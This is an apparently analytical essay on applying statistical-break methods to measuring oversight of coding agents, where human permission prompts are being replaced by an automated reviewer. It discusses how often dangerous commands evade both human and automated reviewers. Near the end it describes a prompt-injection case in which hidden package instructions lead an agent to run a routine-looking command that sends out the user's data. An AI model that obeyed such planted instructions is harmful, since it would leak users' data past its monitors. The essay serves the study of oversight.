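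Industries often split or merge, so one ratio per category may not be enough. Agencies then use a transformation matrix, which records what share of each old category goes to each new one. If 60% of the firms in an old "publishing and printing" category are now classified as publishers and 40% as printers, the agency can divide earlier totals in the same proportions.

Interviewing somebody twice is much harder than classifying a death certificate twice, because the first interview may affect the second. A person and a model can both judge a logged command, like a death certificate, without either knowing the other's answer. This works only if the log keeps the text of the command.

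### Tablets at the airport

Britain's International Passenger Survey shows what happens when an agency can't run its old and new methods side by side. Interviewers stop travellers at airports, ports and the Channel Tunnel, and the travellers' answers are used to estimate tourism, spending and, at the time, migration. The Office for National Statistics replaced the paper questionnaire with tablets between September 2017 and April 2018. *Estimation of Discontinuities from the Introduction of Tablet Based Data Collection* (Smith, van den Brakel and Horsfield, 2024) describes how the agency tried to measure the effect of the change.

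The office decided that randomising travellers, shifts or interviewers would disrupt the fieldwork too much, and it had to train teams one at a time anyway, so tablets reached different sites in different months. Because this phased switch had no random assignment, the office could estimate the discontinuity only from how the series moved before, during and after the rollout.

Before the tablet rollout, the statisticians used simulations to estimate how large a change they could detect ten months after it. The thresholds were about 4.5% for visits to the UK, 11% for spending, and 28% for the number of people migrating to the UK. Tablets could therefore have changed measured immigration by 20% without the statisticians being able to detect it.

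Of the ten series, only visits to the UK by overseas residents had a clear discontinuity by December 2019, estimated at about 234,000 fewer visits a month (standard error 54,000). The pilot had suggested that tablets would record more spending, partly because travellers could read the questions in their own language. The later estimate for visitors' spending in the UK was instead a decrease, but it was not statistically significant.

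The office made no adjustment, even to the series on visits. It made that decision using data up to December 2018, partly because anyone who tests ten series may find a large effect by chance. That argument looks weak for the later estimate, which is more than four standard errors from zero. The other reason is stronger. Britain was preparing to leave the European Union during the rollout, and travel and migration were changing as a result. Smith and colleagues could not separate the effect of Brexit from that of the tablets, so correcting for the tablets might have removed some of the effect of Brexit. For the remaining series, they cautioned that failing to detect a discontinuity doesn't mean there was none.

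### To add or to multiply

After a parallel run, the agency has an old and a new figure for the same period. Call them old_T and new_T. The simplest way to back-cast an earlier figure is to add the difference:

adjusted = old + (new_T − old_T)

This leaves every past rise and fall the same size in points. It makes sense if the new method adds or removes a fixed amount whatever the level. The alternative is to multiply by the ratio:

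adjusted = old × (new_T / old_T)

Multiplying the old figures by a fixed factor makes sense if the new method detects, say, 10% more of whatever was there. It can't produce a negative number, but it rescales past changes. Polivka and Miller recommend it for comparisons over long periods, because the level may have been very different in earlier decades.

Multiplying can push a percentage above 100. For the police survey, van den Brakel and colleagues proposed a third formula, which shrinks the adjustment as the percentage approaches 0 or 100:

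adjusted = old + (new_T − old_T) × [old × (1 − old)] / [old_T × (1 − old_T)]

Here the percentages are written as fractions, so 3% is 0.03. The choice hardly mattered for the police series, which had stayed between 62% and 68%. Refusal rates are low and can change a lot in relative terms, so it would matter more for them. Suppose that during an overlap a person refuses 3.0% of actions and an automated reviewer refuses 2.2%. The developer now wants to know what the automated reviewer would have refused in earlier quarters:

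| Person's refusal rate in an earlier quarter | Add −0.8 points | Multiply by 0.73 | Third formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0% | 6.2% | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| 3.0% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.5% | −0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

All three formulas agree during the overlap because their numbers come from it. A single parallel run can't show which formula is right elsewhere. To find that out, the agency needs a second overlap at a different level or a good reason to believe one of the formulas.

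A factor that works for the total can also be badly wrong for a subgroup. In the American redesign, the multiplicative factor was 1.009 for the overall unemployment rate but 1.69 for men aged 65 and over. Their published rate of 3.2% in 1993 becomes 5.4% with their own factor and stays at 3.2% with the overall one. Their factor was probably so much larger because interviewers using the new questionnaire asked retired people directly whether they wanted a job, full or part time.

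The Dutch police survey did better. Statistics Netherlands used the national gap from 2005 to predict the new survey's 2006 results in 25 police regions, and only one prediction was clearly off. But the margin of error in each region was about ten points either way, so the test could have missed sizeable differences between regions.

Conversion factors can also become outdated when the mix of subgroups changes. If older people become a larger share of the workforce, the overall factor changes even if each age group's factor stays the same. The same could happen with coding agents as their work shifts from fixing bugs to operating software, since a person and an automated reviewer may disagree more about deployments than about bug fixes.

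The method's effect on each group can also change over time. Agencies adopt a new industry classification because the economy has changed, so the shares in a transformation matrix probably weren't the same twenty years earlier. The usual margins of error don't cover this problem, because they reflect sample size and are calculated as if the gap had been constant. Van den Brakel and colleagues mention a case in which researchers recalculated a series from the original records and got results substantially different from those of a simple link.

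Repeating the comparison helps. The 2005 gap in the police survey predicted a national figure of 54.2% for the new survey in 2006, and the actual figure was 55.1%, well within the margin of error. This is encouraging but covers only one year. Statistics Netherlands redesigned its crime survey in 2008 and kept interviewing about 6,000 people a year with the old design until 2012.

Refusals pose a more basic difficulty, because the gap between two reviewers depends on how many of the agent's actions are dangerous. In the invented example, 20 of every 1,000 actions were dangerous, and the person refused 30 while the automated reviewer refused 22. If 30 were dangerous, they would refuse about 32 and 30. The gap would shrink from 8 to about 2, though neither reviewer had changed. A developer that used the earlier figures to convert the automated reviewer's 30 would get 38 by adding the difference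 or 41 by multiplying by the ratio, when the person would have refused about 32. A single conversion factor isn't enough, so the developer would need each reviewer's sensitivity and false alarm rate.

### Publishing the break

The most cautious option is to publish the discontinuity for the period of overlap and leave earlier figures unadjusted. This avoids doubtful assumptions about earlier years, but users who want a long series then have to build their own, and their versions will differ. van den Brakel and colleagues note that the agency probably knows the data best, which is a reason for it to publish a single adjusted series.

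Agencies differ in whether they revise earlier figures after changing a method. BLS gave researchers conversion factors but did not revise its official historical figures. Statistics Netherlands redesigned its labour force survey in 2010, which raised the unemployment estimate by 55,000 people, and again in 2012, which lowered it by 2,000. Between the two redesigns, it published unemployment at the old level. It then moved to the new level and back-cast the earlier years at the same time, so that users had to deal with the change only once.

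*Quality procedures for survey transitions* recommends that an agency warn users in advance about the redesign and its possible consequences, and involve them in deciding which differences the experiment must be able to detect. When the agency makes the change, it should publish its reasons, descriptions of both designs, the estimated discontinuities, any revised figures, and the methods used to produce them. If it doesn't correct for the break, it should also advise users on how to handle it. The British passenger survey followed much of this advice. Its published estimates came with a warning that comparisons over time would be less reliable during and after the rollout.

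Estimates of a discontinuity may change as more data arrive, so the guidelines raise the need for a revision policy. In the American case, BLS added a note to the original 1994 article saying that some of its initial estimates were inaccurate and directing readers to the later paper, so anyone who had already used the half-point figure could at least find out that it was wrong.

An agency also has to plan much of the analysis before it sees the results. The guidelines for experiments call for specifying in advance which outcomes to test, the smallest difference that matters, the sample size and the method of analysis. Polivka and Miller used the same model for every series, partly because choosing a new one for each series would have looked less objective.

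The choice of back-casting method can change the size of the trend, as the invented refusal rates show. Suppose the person refused 7% of actions in an earlier quarter and the automated reviewer refuses 2.2% now. Refusals have fallen by about 65% if the developer back-casts by adding, or about 57% if it multiplies. Both formulas are defensible, so a company that wanted to present its agent as much improved could calculate both and pick the first. It could also choose a convenient overlap period, or drop a category of commands that weakens the apparent improvement.

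Writing the formula down beforehand removes that freedom, provided people outside the company can see the plan and its date, but the formula can still be wrong. The American agencies planned their parallel survey years ahead and still got the wrong answer at first, so a plan needs a way to correct errors openly, with the original estimate left on the record. AI developers have a stronger reason than most statistical offices to accept such limits, because the series they would be linking measures their own product.

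## What does it show when a person and an automated reviewer judge the same actions?

The closest published equivalent of a parallel run for coding agents is an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, a week before auto mode became the default. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work in a purpose-built test environment. They knew only that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Auto mode judged the same commands, much as health statisticians code one death certificate under two classifications.

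The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. Auto mode therefore blocked the other 137 commands that testers refused, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
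| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Chance can't explain the gap. McNemar's test, the usual test for matched pairs, uses only the cases on which the two observers disagree. If testers and auto mode were equally good, the 806 disagreements should split about evenly, but they split 800 to 6. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares variants of the test.

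The table also shows that keeping a person as a backup to auto mode would add little for commands like these and people this inattentive. Requiring approval from both would have stopped the command 943 times out of 1,053. That is 6 more than with auto mode alone, a gain of about half a percentage point.

### A factor for catches, not for refusals

Dividing 937 by 143 gives a conversion factor of 6.55: for each dangerous command the testers stopped, auto mode stopped about six and a half. The factor is a ratio of two counts from the same sample, so its margin of error has to allow for the overlap between them. *Comparison of predictive values with paired samples* (2024) handles a similar ratio by working with its logarithm, adding the variances of the two parts and subtracting twice their covariance. For a table like this one the result simplifies to the number of disagreements divided by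 the product of the two totals:

variance of ln(937/143) = (800 + 6) / (937 × 143) = 0.0060

The square root is 0.078, and 1.96 times that is 0.152. The logarithm of 6.55 is 1.880, so the 95% interval runs from 1.728 to 2.032 on the log scale, or about 5.6 to 7.6 as a factor.

If auto mode stops 655 dangerous commands in a quarter, a developer could use this ratio to estimate that people like the testers would have stopped about 100 of them. The developer can't multiply an old count of refusals by 6.55, because the ratio covers only dangerous commands, while a refusal count also includes false alarms.

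Suppose people refuse 3% of harmless actions, an assumption, and auto mode refuses 0.4%, the figure from Anthropic's own testing that Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, cite. With the sensitivities from the experiment, 1,000 actions then produce these refusals:

| Dangerous actions per 1,000 | Refusals by people | Refusals by auto mode | Auto mode ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|
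| 1 | 30.1 | 4.9 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 32.1 | 21.7 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 92.6 | 2.3 |

The ratio of catches is 6.55 in every row, but the ratio of refusals varies fourteenfold and is below one in the first two rows. A developer that applied 6.55 to all refusals would get even the direction of the change wrong in those two rows. To use the factor on the old series, the developer would have to search the logged refusals for the ones that stopped something dangerous.

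### The factor grows as people tire

The testers did worse the more prompts they had already answered. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Dividing 89% by each figure gives a factor of about 5 early on and about 18 later, so 6.55 describes a particular mixture of early and late prompts. A different mixture would have given a different number. In the table below, every prompt counts as either early or late, which is a simplification:

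| Share of dangerous commands that come late | Average human sensitivity | Conversion factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 5.2 |
| Half | 11% | 8.1 |
| Four fifths | 7.4% | 12 |
| All | 5% | 18 |

If auto mode stops 890 of 1,000 dangerous commands, the overall factor gives a human equivalent of 136. But people would have stopped about 170 if all the commands had come early in a session, and about 50 if all had come late. A developer using one factor for every session would understate the number people would have caught in short sessions and overstate it nearly threefold in long ones. If sessions also got longer over the year, the converted series would drift even if the agent had not changed.

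Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An hour of uninterrupted work in auto mode has no exact counterpart in the manual period, when the user would have faced many prompts in that hour or given up and bypassed them. To choose the right factor, the developer has to estimate how many prompts a person would already have answered by that point in the session under the old rules.

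Improving auto mode would change the overall factor less than one might expect. A perfect reviewer would have stopped all 1,053 commands, for a factor of 7.4. Most of the possible change in the factor comes from people's decisions, which nobody measures once people stop answering prompts.

Human sensitivity is more usefully treated as a property of the oversight regime than of the person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. In its model of a reviewer who tires, safety is highest when the guard sends only some of the actions, because routine requests use up attention the reviewer will need for a dangerous one. This result comes from simulation, not from observing people, but the testers' decline fits it. If people were asked about only five actions a day, the conversion factor might be well under 5.

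The decline from 17% to 5% needs some caution because each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. People who click through prompts without reading them reach the fiftieth sooner, so the testers who met the command late may have been more careless to begin with, as well as more tired. Anthropic's account omits the number of testers in each group and how the vendor chose when to make the swap. Fatigue is still the most likely main cause, supported by survey respondents who admitted becoming less careful over time, but the size of its effect on any one person is uncertain. Distinguishing fatigue from existing carelessness matters a good deal for deciding whether to give reviewers a break, but less for converting a series, as long as the same kinds of people end up in long sessions.

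### Can the overlap reveal what both missed?

The 110 commands in the last cell of the table are known only because the vendor planted them. In ordinary work, nobody has a list of the dangerous actions that both the person and the automated reviewer missed. An old technique can estimate how many there are, and in this experiment the estimate can be tested against the known count.

The technique is capture-recapture. An ecologist catches some fish, marks them and lets them go, then comes back and catches some more. If half of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half the population. Epidemiologists do the same with two lists of patients: the more the lists overlap, the fewer cases both are likely to have missed. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which estimates the total number of hepatitis A cases from two sets of records, uses Chapman's version of the formula, in which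 L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of cases on each list and a is the number on both:

N = (L₁ + 1)(L₂ + 1) / (a + 1) − 1

With counts of 937 and 143 and an overlap of 137, the formula estimates a total of 978 dangerous commands, with a 95% interval of about 947 to 1,008. The true total was 1,053. The testers and auto mode together stopped 943, so the estimate implies that 35 got past both, but 110 actually did. The estimate is therefore 7% too low for the total, but about two thirds too low for the number of commands that got past both, which matters most.

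The formula assumes that being on one list makes a case no more likely to be on the other. But auto mode was more likely to block commands that testers refused (96%) than those they approved (88%). It missed 6 of the testers' 143 refusals, when it would have missed about 16 if the two were independent. That difference of ten made the formula's estimate 75 commands too low. Epidemiologists check for such dependence with an odds ratio, and *The Czech Surveillance System for Invasive Pneumococcal Disease, 2008-2013* treats a value above 1 as a sign of positive dependence. For this table it is (137 × 110) / (800 × 6), or 3.1.

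The likely reason is that some commands were hard for both. An invented split of the 1,053 commands into two kinds reproduces the table exactly:

| | Stopped by both | Auto mode only | Tester only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier commands | 134 | 703 | 3 | 13 | 853 |
| Harder commands | 3 | 97 | 3 | 97 | 200 |
| **All** | **137** | **800** | **6** | **110** | **1,053** |

Auto mode stops 98% of the easier commands and half of the harder ones, while testers stop 16% and 3%. Within each kind of command, auto mode's and testers' decisions are almost independent, and the simple form of the formula (L₁ × L₂ / a) estimates totals of about 856 and 200, close to the true numbers. The formula fails only when the two kinds are mixed. Fatigue alone can't cause this failure, because auto mode's rate didn't vary with session length.

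Disease registers have the same problem. In *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, the researchers expected milder cases of whooping cough to be less likely to be tested, test positive or be reported, so mild cases tend to be missing from every list. The usual advice, repeated in *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, is to use at least three sources, which lets researchers assess the dependence between two of them. For a coding agent, a later audit by a third party could serve as the third source. But all three would miss a command that is dangerous because of a file no observer opens.

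Positive dependence, meaning that the person and the automated reviewer tend to catch the same commands, lowers the estimate. A developer could still treat 35 as a rough minimum for the number of dangerous commands that got through, but shouldn't publish it as the number missed.

### How far the result travels

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a database disappeared, which probably made them less careful than a developer at work. Knowing that somebody was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Evidence from real work gives little reason to think that ownership alone makes people vigilant. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that even most of the developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully often let some of its actions through without a close look. Still, owners know what they meant the agent to do, and the testers lacked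 that knowledge.

That knowledge matters most for commands that are dangerous only in context, but the vendor planted clearly dangerous ones. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested automated reviewers on less obvious cases in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, such as a request to delete old files that doesn't mention whose files. Claude Code's reviewer stopped 11 of 24 actions (46%) that went beyond the permitted scope, and the reviewers in Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code stopped 7% and 20%. For 132 of the 143 such actions across the three products, the rule that made the action wrong appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs, so the reviewer could hardly have known it, though the user might have. On actions like these, the conversion factor could be far below 6.55. It would fall below 1 only if people stopped more than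 the 46% that Claude Code's reviewer did, which seems optimistic given how they handle prompts, but the study had no human reviewers for comparison.

People also have trouble with subtle problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but they often missed silent ones and remained confident. Reading code differs from approving commands, but the result suggests that 13.6% may be a generous estimate for less obvious dangers. The person's and the automated reviewer's sensitivities probably both fall as the danger gets harder to see, and the experiment can't show which falls faster.

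Because each tester judged only one command, 13.6% could mean that everyone stops about one command in seven, or that one person in seven stops everything and the rest stop nothing, and the two would call for different remedies. Anthropic also doesn't report how many distinct commands the vendor used. If the vendor showed a few dozen commands to many testers each, auto mode's 1,053 verdicts are not all independent, and the interval of 5.6 to 7.6 is too narrow. The automated reviewer's verdicts also vary a little between runs. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of 24 actions the first time, and when Yang and colleagues gave it the same actions again under their original requests, it missed 10 in one repeat and 16 in another.

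The missing false alarm comparison is a more serious gap. A reviewer that refused everything would score 100% on this test. Auto mode plainly doesn't do that, but the experiment gives no false alarm rate for the testers, which a developer also needs to convert refusals.

Anthropic was also testing its own product. An outside vendor recorded the answers, and a result of 800 to 6 is too lopsided for mild favouritism to have produced it. The choice of commands leaves more room for bias, because auto mode targets irreversible and destructive actions, and a set of commands built around that description would make it look better. The direction of the result is still convincing, but the exact ratio is specific to this set of commands.

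Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a weblog about language models, reached a similar view the day after Anthropic published. He accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worried more about prompt injection, where someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads, and wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims to have largely stopped it. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests, using a tool that secretly sends out the user's data. The command looks routine, so probably neither a person nor the automated reviewer would stop it. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which would reduce the damage from a missed command but wouldn't help anyone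 spot it.

### A better parallel run

A developer that wanted a usable conversion between human and automated verdicts would recruit people who consent to occasional harmless tests while working on their own projects, and randomly assign them to manual approval or auto mode. In the manual approval group, the automated reviewer would silently judge every prompt too, so each action would have both verdicts. The auto mode group is needed because a block changes what the agent does next, and only random assignment shows how much the agent's actions differ between the two modes. Swapping the groups halfway through would reveal any effect of the study itself.

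Some people assigned to manual approval will get tired of it and leave. Medical researchers know this problem from screening trials. van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, reanalysed a trial of cervical screening in which more women dropped out when they had to have a clinician take the sample. If those women were also at higher risk, the standard comparison would be biased. Their solution gives everyone who tests positive on the first test the second test too, confirms who has the disease, and uses only the confirmed cases:

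relative sensitivity = (share of B's catches that A also catches) / (share of A's catches that B also catches)

With auto mode as A and the testers as B, that is (137/143) / (137/937), or again 6.55. The method doesn't require counting the dangerous actions that both missed, so it would work on real actions. Under auto mode, the developer would show each blocked action to the user as an ordinary prompt, mixed with harmless ones so that seeing a prompt wouldn't reveal that the action had been blocked. Outside judges who didn't know who had stopped each action would then decide which actions were dangerous.

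Real dangers are rare, so the run would also need seeded test commands of varying severity. Anthropic already has a severity scale, on which 0 is a reversible change in the local workspace, 7 is something like deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company. The commands should vary separately in how obvious the danger is, since a catastrophic one can look routine. Several people should grade each command beforehand, because raters agreed only moderately when they labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

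Each dangerous command also needs a harmless counterpart. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) pairs dangerous tasks with "safe twins", which have the same request and the same command but a harmless effect. Reviewers that relied on the text alone blocked both. Blocking only the dangerous version shows that a person or model has understood the effect, while blocking both shows that they have only reacted to the wording.

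The sample size depends heavily on what the developer wants to know. To establish merely which observer catches more, the paired formula in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives about seven dangerous commands at 80% power, or perhaps a dozen in practice, because the approximation is poor for numbers that small. Estimating the factor itself takes many more. If d is the share of commands on which the two disagree, and s_P and s_A are the sensitivities of the person and the automated reviewer, a 95% interval that extends from the estimate divided by 1.2 to the estimate times 1.2 requires

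n = d × (1.96 / ln 1.2)² / (s_P × s_A)

The following figures assume that auto mode also stops 96% of whatever people stop, as it did in the experiment:

| Quantity to estimate | Assumed rates, person and auto mode | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| Factor early in a session | 17% and 89% | 560 seeded commands |
| Factor after 50 prompts | 5% and 89% | 2,200 seeded commands |
| Ratio of false alarm rates | 3% and 0.4% | 33,000 harmless prompts |

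Late prompts require four times as many commands because people stop so few of them. With three grades of severity, the first two rows add up to about 8,300 seeded commands. That requires about 2,800 people if each sees three commands, placed at random points and never two of the same grade at the same stage. Harder commands would require even larger samples if people stop fewer of them. Harmless prompts are easier to collect, since 2,800 people who each answer 50 prompts produce 140,000. Without seeding, and with 2% of actions dangerous, the late-session factor alone would require about 110,000 real actions, all reviewed by people who have already answered 50 prompts.

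## What can be recovered if there was no planned overlap?

In the US National Health Interview Survey, the rate of childhood asthma rose by about 5% a year from 1980 to 1995, reaching 75 per 1,000 children. The survey changed its questions in 1997 without running the old and new versions in parallel. The measured rate was 54 that year and 53 the next, which looked on a chart like a sharp fall after a fifteen-year rise.

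*Measuring Childhood Asthma Prevalence Before and After the 1997 Redesign* (CDC, 2000) gives both sets of questions. The old survey asked whether anyone in the family had had asthma during the past 12 months. The new one asked whether a health professional had ever said the child had asthma and, if so, whether the child had had an attack in the past 12 months. So a child whose medicine prevented attacks could be counted before 1997 but not after.

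The old series was also weakest in its final year, 1996, because field tests of the redesign cut the sample by 40%. That year's figure of 62 per 1,000 was below the 1995 figure by only about the margin of error. Comparisons between groups changed too, with the rate for Hispanic children 17% above that for non-Hispanic white children in 1995–96 but similar to it in 1997 and 1998. CDC concluded that the new estimates weren't comparable with the old ones and treated 1997 as the start of a new trend.

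Akinbami, Schoendorf and Parker (2003), in *US Childhood Asthma Prevalence Estimates*, could partly correct for the change of questions because the 1988 survey happened to have asked some families the old question, some a set closer to the new ones, and some both. Depending on how they measured the difference, they raised the 1997 figure of 5.4% by 19% or 34%, to 6.5% or 7.3%. The change of questions therefore probably explains much of the apparent fall. But the two confidence intervals together run from 5.6% to 8.2%, which is consistent with no fall since 1995 or with a fall of a quarter. The correction also assumes that the old and new questions gave results that differed by as much in 1997 as in 1988.

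Nobody designed the 1988 survey to link the two series. A developer that has already replaced human reviewers with an automated one may have a similar but much larger accidental overlap in its stored logs.

### Re-scoring old logs

The developer can show the automated reviewer each action that people approved or refused, and record what it would have decided. Every action then has two verdicts, as in a parallel run. Survey agencies can do the same when only the processing of answers changes, as with the industry codes, but not when the question changes, because they can't find out how parents would have answered a different question in 1995.

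Re-scoring also removes the need for a conversion factor. If people refused 30 of every 1,000 actions in one month and 70 in an earlier one, the developer can re-score both months and get the automated reviewer's rate for each. The developer doesn't have to guess whether the human and automated rates differ by a fixed amount or a fixed ratio. A change in the share of dangerous actions doesn't distort the comparison either, because the reviewer judges the actions themselves.

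The main assumption is that the reviewer's verdict on a stored action matches the one it would have given at the time, which requires the log to contain whatever the reviewer would have looked at. Anthropic has given auto mode more of this context. It now sees the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code, and it checks whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code there. The same command can be routine or a leak depending on the destination, and a reviewer can't tell which from an old log that holds only the conversation and the command.

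When the state at the time of an action is unknown, the developer can score the action under each possible state and publish a range. If the reviewer would refuse 22 of a month's 1,000 actions whatever the destination, and 5 more only if the destination was public, its refusal rate for that month is between 2.2% and 2.7%.

The developer also has to cut the transcript off where the prompt appeared. Otherwise the reviewer may read the user's next message ("no, not those branches") and go along with the user's decision instead of making its own. Logs used to tune the reviewer have a similar problem, so the developer should score them separately or leave them out.

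Refused actions never ran, so if people refused a command that the reviewer would allow, the log can't show whether the refusal prevented damage or stopped something harmless. Approved actions are easier to check because the log may record the result. Re-scoring can therefore show how often people and the reviewer disagree more reliably than it can show which was right.

A disagreement also affects the rest of the session. Suppose a session has 40 actions and the automated reviewer would have blocked the twelfth, which the user approved. The 28 actions after it come from a session that would have gone differently under the automated reviewer. Scoring all 40 is still the right way to compare the two observers, since both judge the same actions. But to predict what the log would have looked like under the automated reviewer, the developer should stop at the twelfth. This discards mostly late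 actions, and people in Anthropic's experiment were least attentive late in a session.

A more basic limit is that the log contains only what the agent did while people were approving its actions. Clarifying questions and rejected plans kept some commands out of the log. Re-scoring therefore measures how the two reviewers differ on the old actions, but not how they would differ on what an agent attempts when it works alone for hours. The reviewer can also score commands that ran under a broad allow-rule, but there is no human verdict to compare those scores with.

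Many logs won't be available. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), organisations can export permission decisions and mode changes, with an identifier that links each event to the prompt that triggered it. That would let a developer or customer reconstruct what the agent was doing when it asked for permission. But an organisation has to switch the export on, and the default settings leave out the command text. Other organisations have agreements that stop the developer from keeping their data. When Anthropic graded stored sessions in 2026, it used only accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. Companies with the most sensitive code may well be the least likely to opt in, so a re-scored series could leave out the work where mistakes would do the most harm.

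### Users who choose their own reviewer

That analysis shows why using one grader for both regimes doesn't make them comparable. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a production-level harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

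Auto mode was optional then, so the two sets of sessions came from people who had chosen different modes. In customer interviews that Anthropic published, an engineer at the software company Gusto said he leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code. Anthropic also recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. If many users follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more production-level harm simply because they contain more production work. Some of the gap between 6.3% and 2.4% may therefore come from differences in the work rather than the reviewer, and the published figures don't show how much.

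A staggered rollout can avoid this problem because the developer, rather than the user, chooses the date of the switch. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for Pro, Max and Team plans but left it optional for Enterprise customers and people using Claude through the API or a cloud platform. Only the first three plans had the new default until version 2.1.283 extended it to others.

The standard method for such data is difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the group that switched and subtracts the change in the group that hadn't switched yet. With invented figures for refusals per 1,000 attempted actions:

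| | July | Early September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Team | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Enterprise and other plans | 24 | 22 | −2 |
| **Difference-in-differences** | | | **−8** |

The second group's fall of 2 is an estimate of whatever affected both groups, such as a better model or a quiet August. The remaining 8 is the estimated effect of the new default.

This estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new default. The developer can't observe that, but it can check whether the groups moved together in the months before August. It also has to decide whether "the same amount" means the same number of points or the same percentage. Enterprise refusals fell by 2 points, or about 8%. If the first group would also have fallen by 8%, it would have reached 27.5, and the effect would be −7.5 instead of −8. The two estimates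 differ more when the groups start further apart.

To account for users who choose their own mode, the method counts everyone on a plan in that plan's figures, whichever mode they use. In August, people with a pinned default saw no change, and others who had picked a different mode could get a one-time prompt asking whether to switch. Removing either kind of user from the first group would bring back the selection problem.

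The estimate of −8 refusals per 1,000 actions averages over people who switched modes and people who didn't. Suppose that auto mode's share of actions rose from 30% to 75% in the first group and from 20% to 25% in the second. The new default then moved an extra 40% of actions into auto mode, and dividing −8 by 0.40 gives −20 refusals per 1,000 for the actions that moved. That figure applies to people who accept whatever default they get, and is weak evidence about engineers who insist on checking production work. It is also valid only if the new default affected refusals solely by changing people's mode.

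When the other plans switch, the developer can repeat the calculation using the first group as the comparison. If Enterprise refusals then fall from 22 to 16 while the first group's rise from 20 to 21, the second estimate is −7, close to the first. A very different result would suggest that the groups respond differently or that the first group was still adjusting to auto mode. Once everyone has switched, the developer no longer has an unswitched group for comparison.

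Millions of actions can make these estimates look more precise than they are. They reduce random error, but there are still only two groups of plans, and a single event can affect one group but not the other. A large company might start a risky migration in September, or a new model might reach subscribers before Enterprise customers. A developer could avoid most of this problem by randomly assigning switch dates to hundreds of organisations, much as Australia did with its interviewers.

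Difference-in-differences also measures more than re-scoring does, because the −20 includes the change of reviewer, the change in which actions get reviewed, and any change in how the agent behaves in auto mode. A change in the agent's behavior is real, and a risk series ought to show it. Suppose people had refused 36 of every 1,000 actions in the work that moved, and re-scoring those actions shows that auto mode would have refused 12. If auto mode refuses 16 per 1,000 after the switch, the change of reviewer accounts for a fall of 24, and something else has added 4. Subtracting the whole −20 as a discontinuity would hide those 4 extra refusals, which could mean that the agent is taking more risks or that more of its commands now reach a reviewer.

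### A series that moves with the regime

Anthropic reports that, across all Claude Code usage, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions. This increase is a useful test of what counts as a discontinuity. For example, a session that used to stop every 4 minutes would now stop every 36, so a six-hour day would have 10 stops instead of 90.

Someone who treated stops as a sign of trouble would report an 89% improvement. Most of it would come from removing prompts. Some may come from the kind of work people give to auto mode. The Nuro engineer, for example, started one agent at 10 p.m. and it ran until 5 a.m., a job few people would have attempted if they had to approve each step. Anthropic doesn't separate these two causes or define an interruption, so the figure can't be used as a conversion factor for human interventions.

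It can help to date the change, however. Because working time between stops responds so strongly to the regime, it should jump in each group when auto mode actually takes hold there, which may be some time after the announcement. The jump for a whole plan will be much smaller than ninefold. Suppose manual sessions stop nine times as often per hour, and auto mode's share of working hours rises from 30% to 75%. Stops per hour, as a fraction of the fully manual rate, then go from

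0.70 + 0.30/9 = 0.73

to

0.25 + 0.75/9 = 0.33

so the average time between stops rises 2.2 times. If the plans that weren't due to switch show a similar jump in the same week, they aren't a clean comparison group.

### Estimating the break from the trend

If everyone switched on one day and the logs are gone, the developer has only the series itself. It can still ask how far the figures after the change lie from where the earlier trend was heading. A structural time series model does this by splitting the series into parts:

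y(t) = L(t) + β·x(t) + e(t)

Here y(t) is the published figure, L(t) is the trend and e(t) is random error. x(t) is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards, so β is the discontinuity. Suppose monthly refusals per 1,000 actions are 34, 33, 32 and 31 before the change, then 22 and 21 after it. The trend was falling by 1 a month and would have given 30 and 29, so β is −8.

Real trends bend, so the model usually lets the slope g change a little at each step:

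L(t) = L(t−1) + g(t−1)

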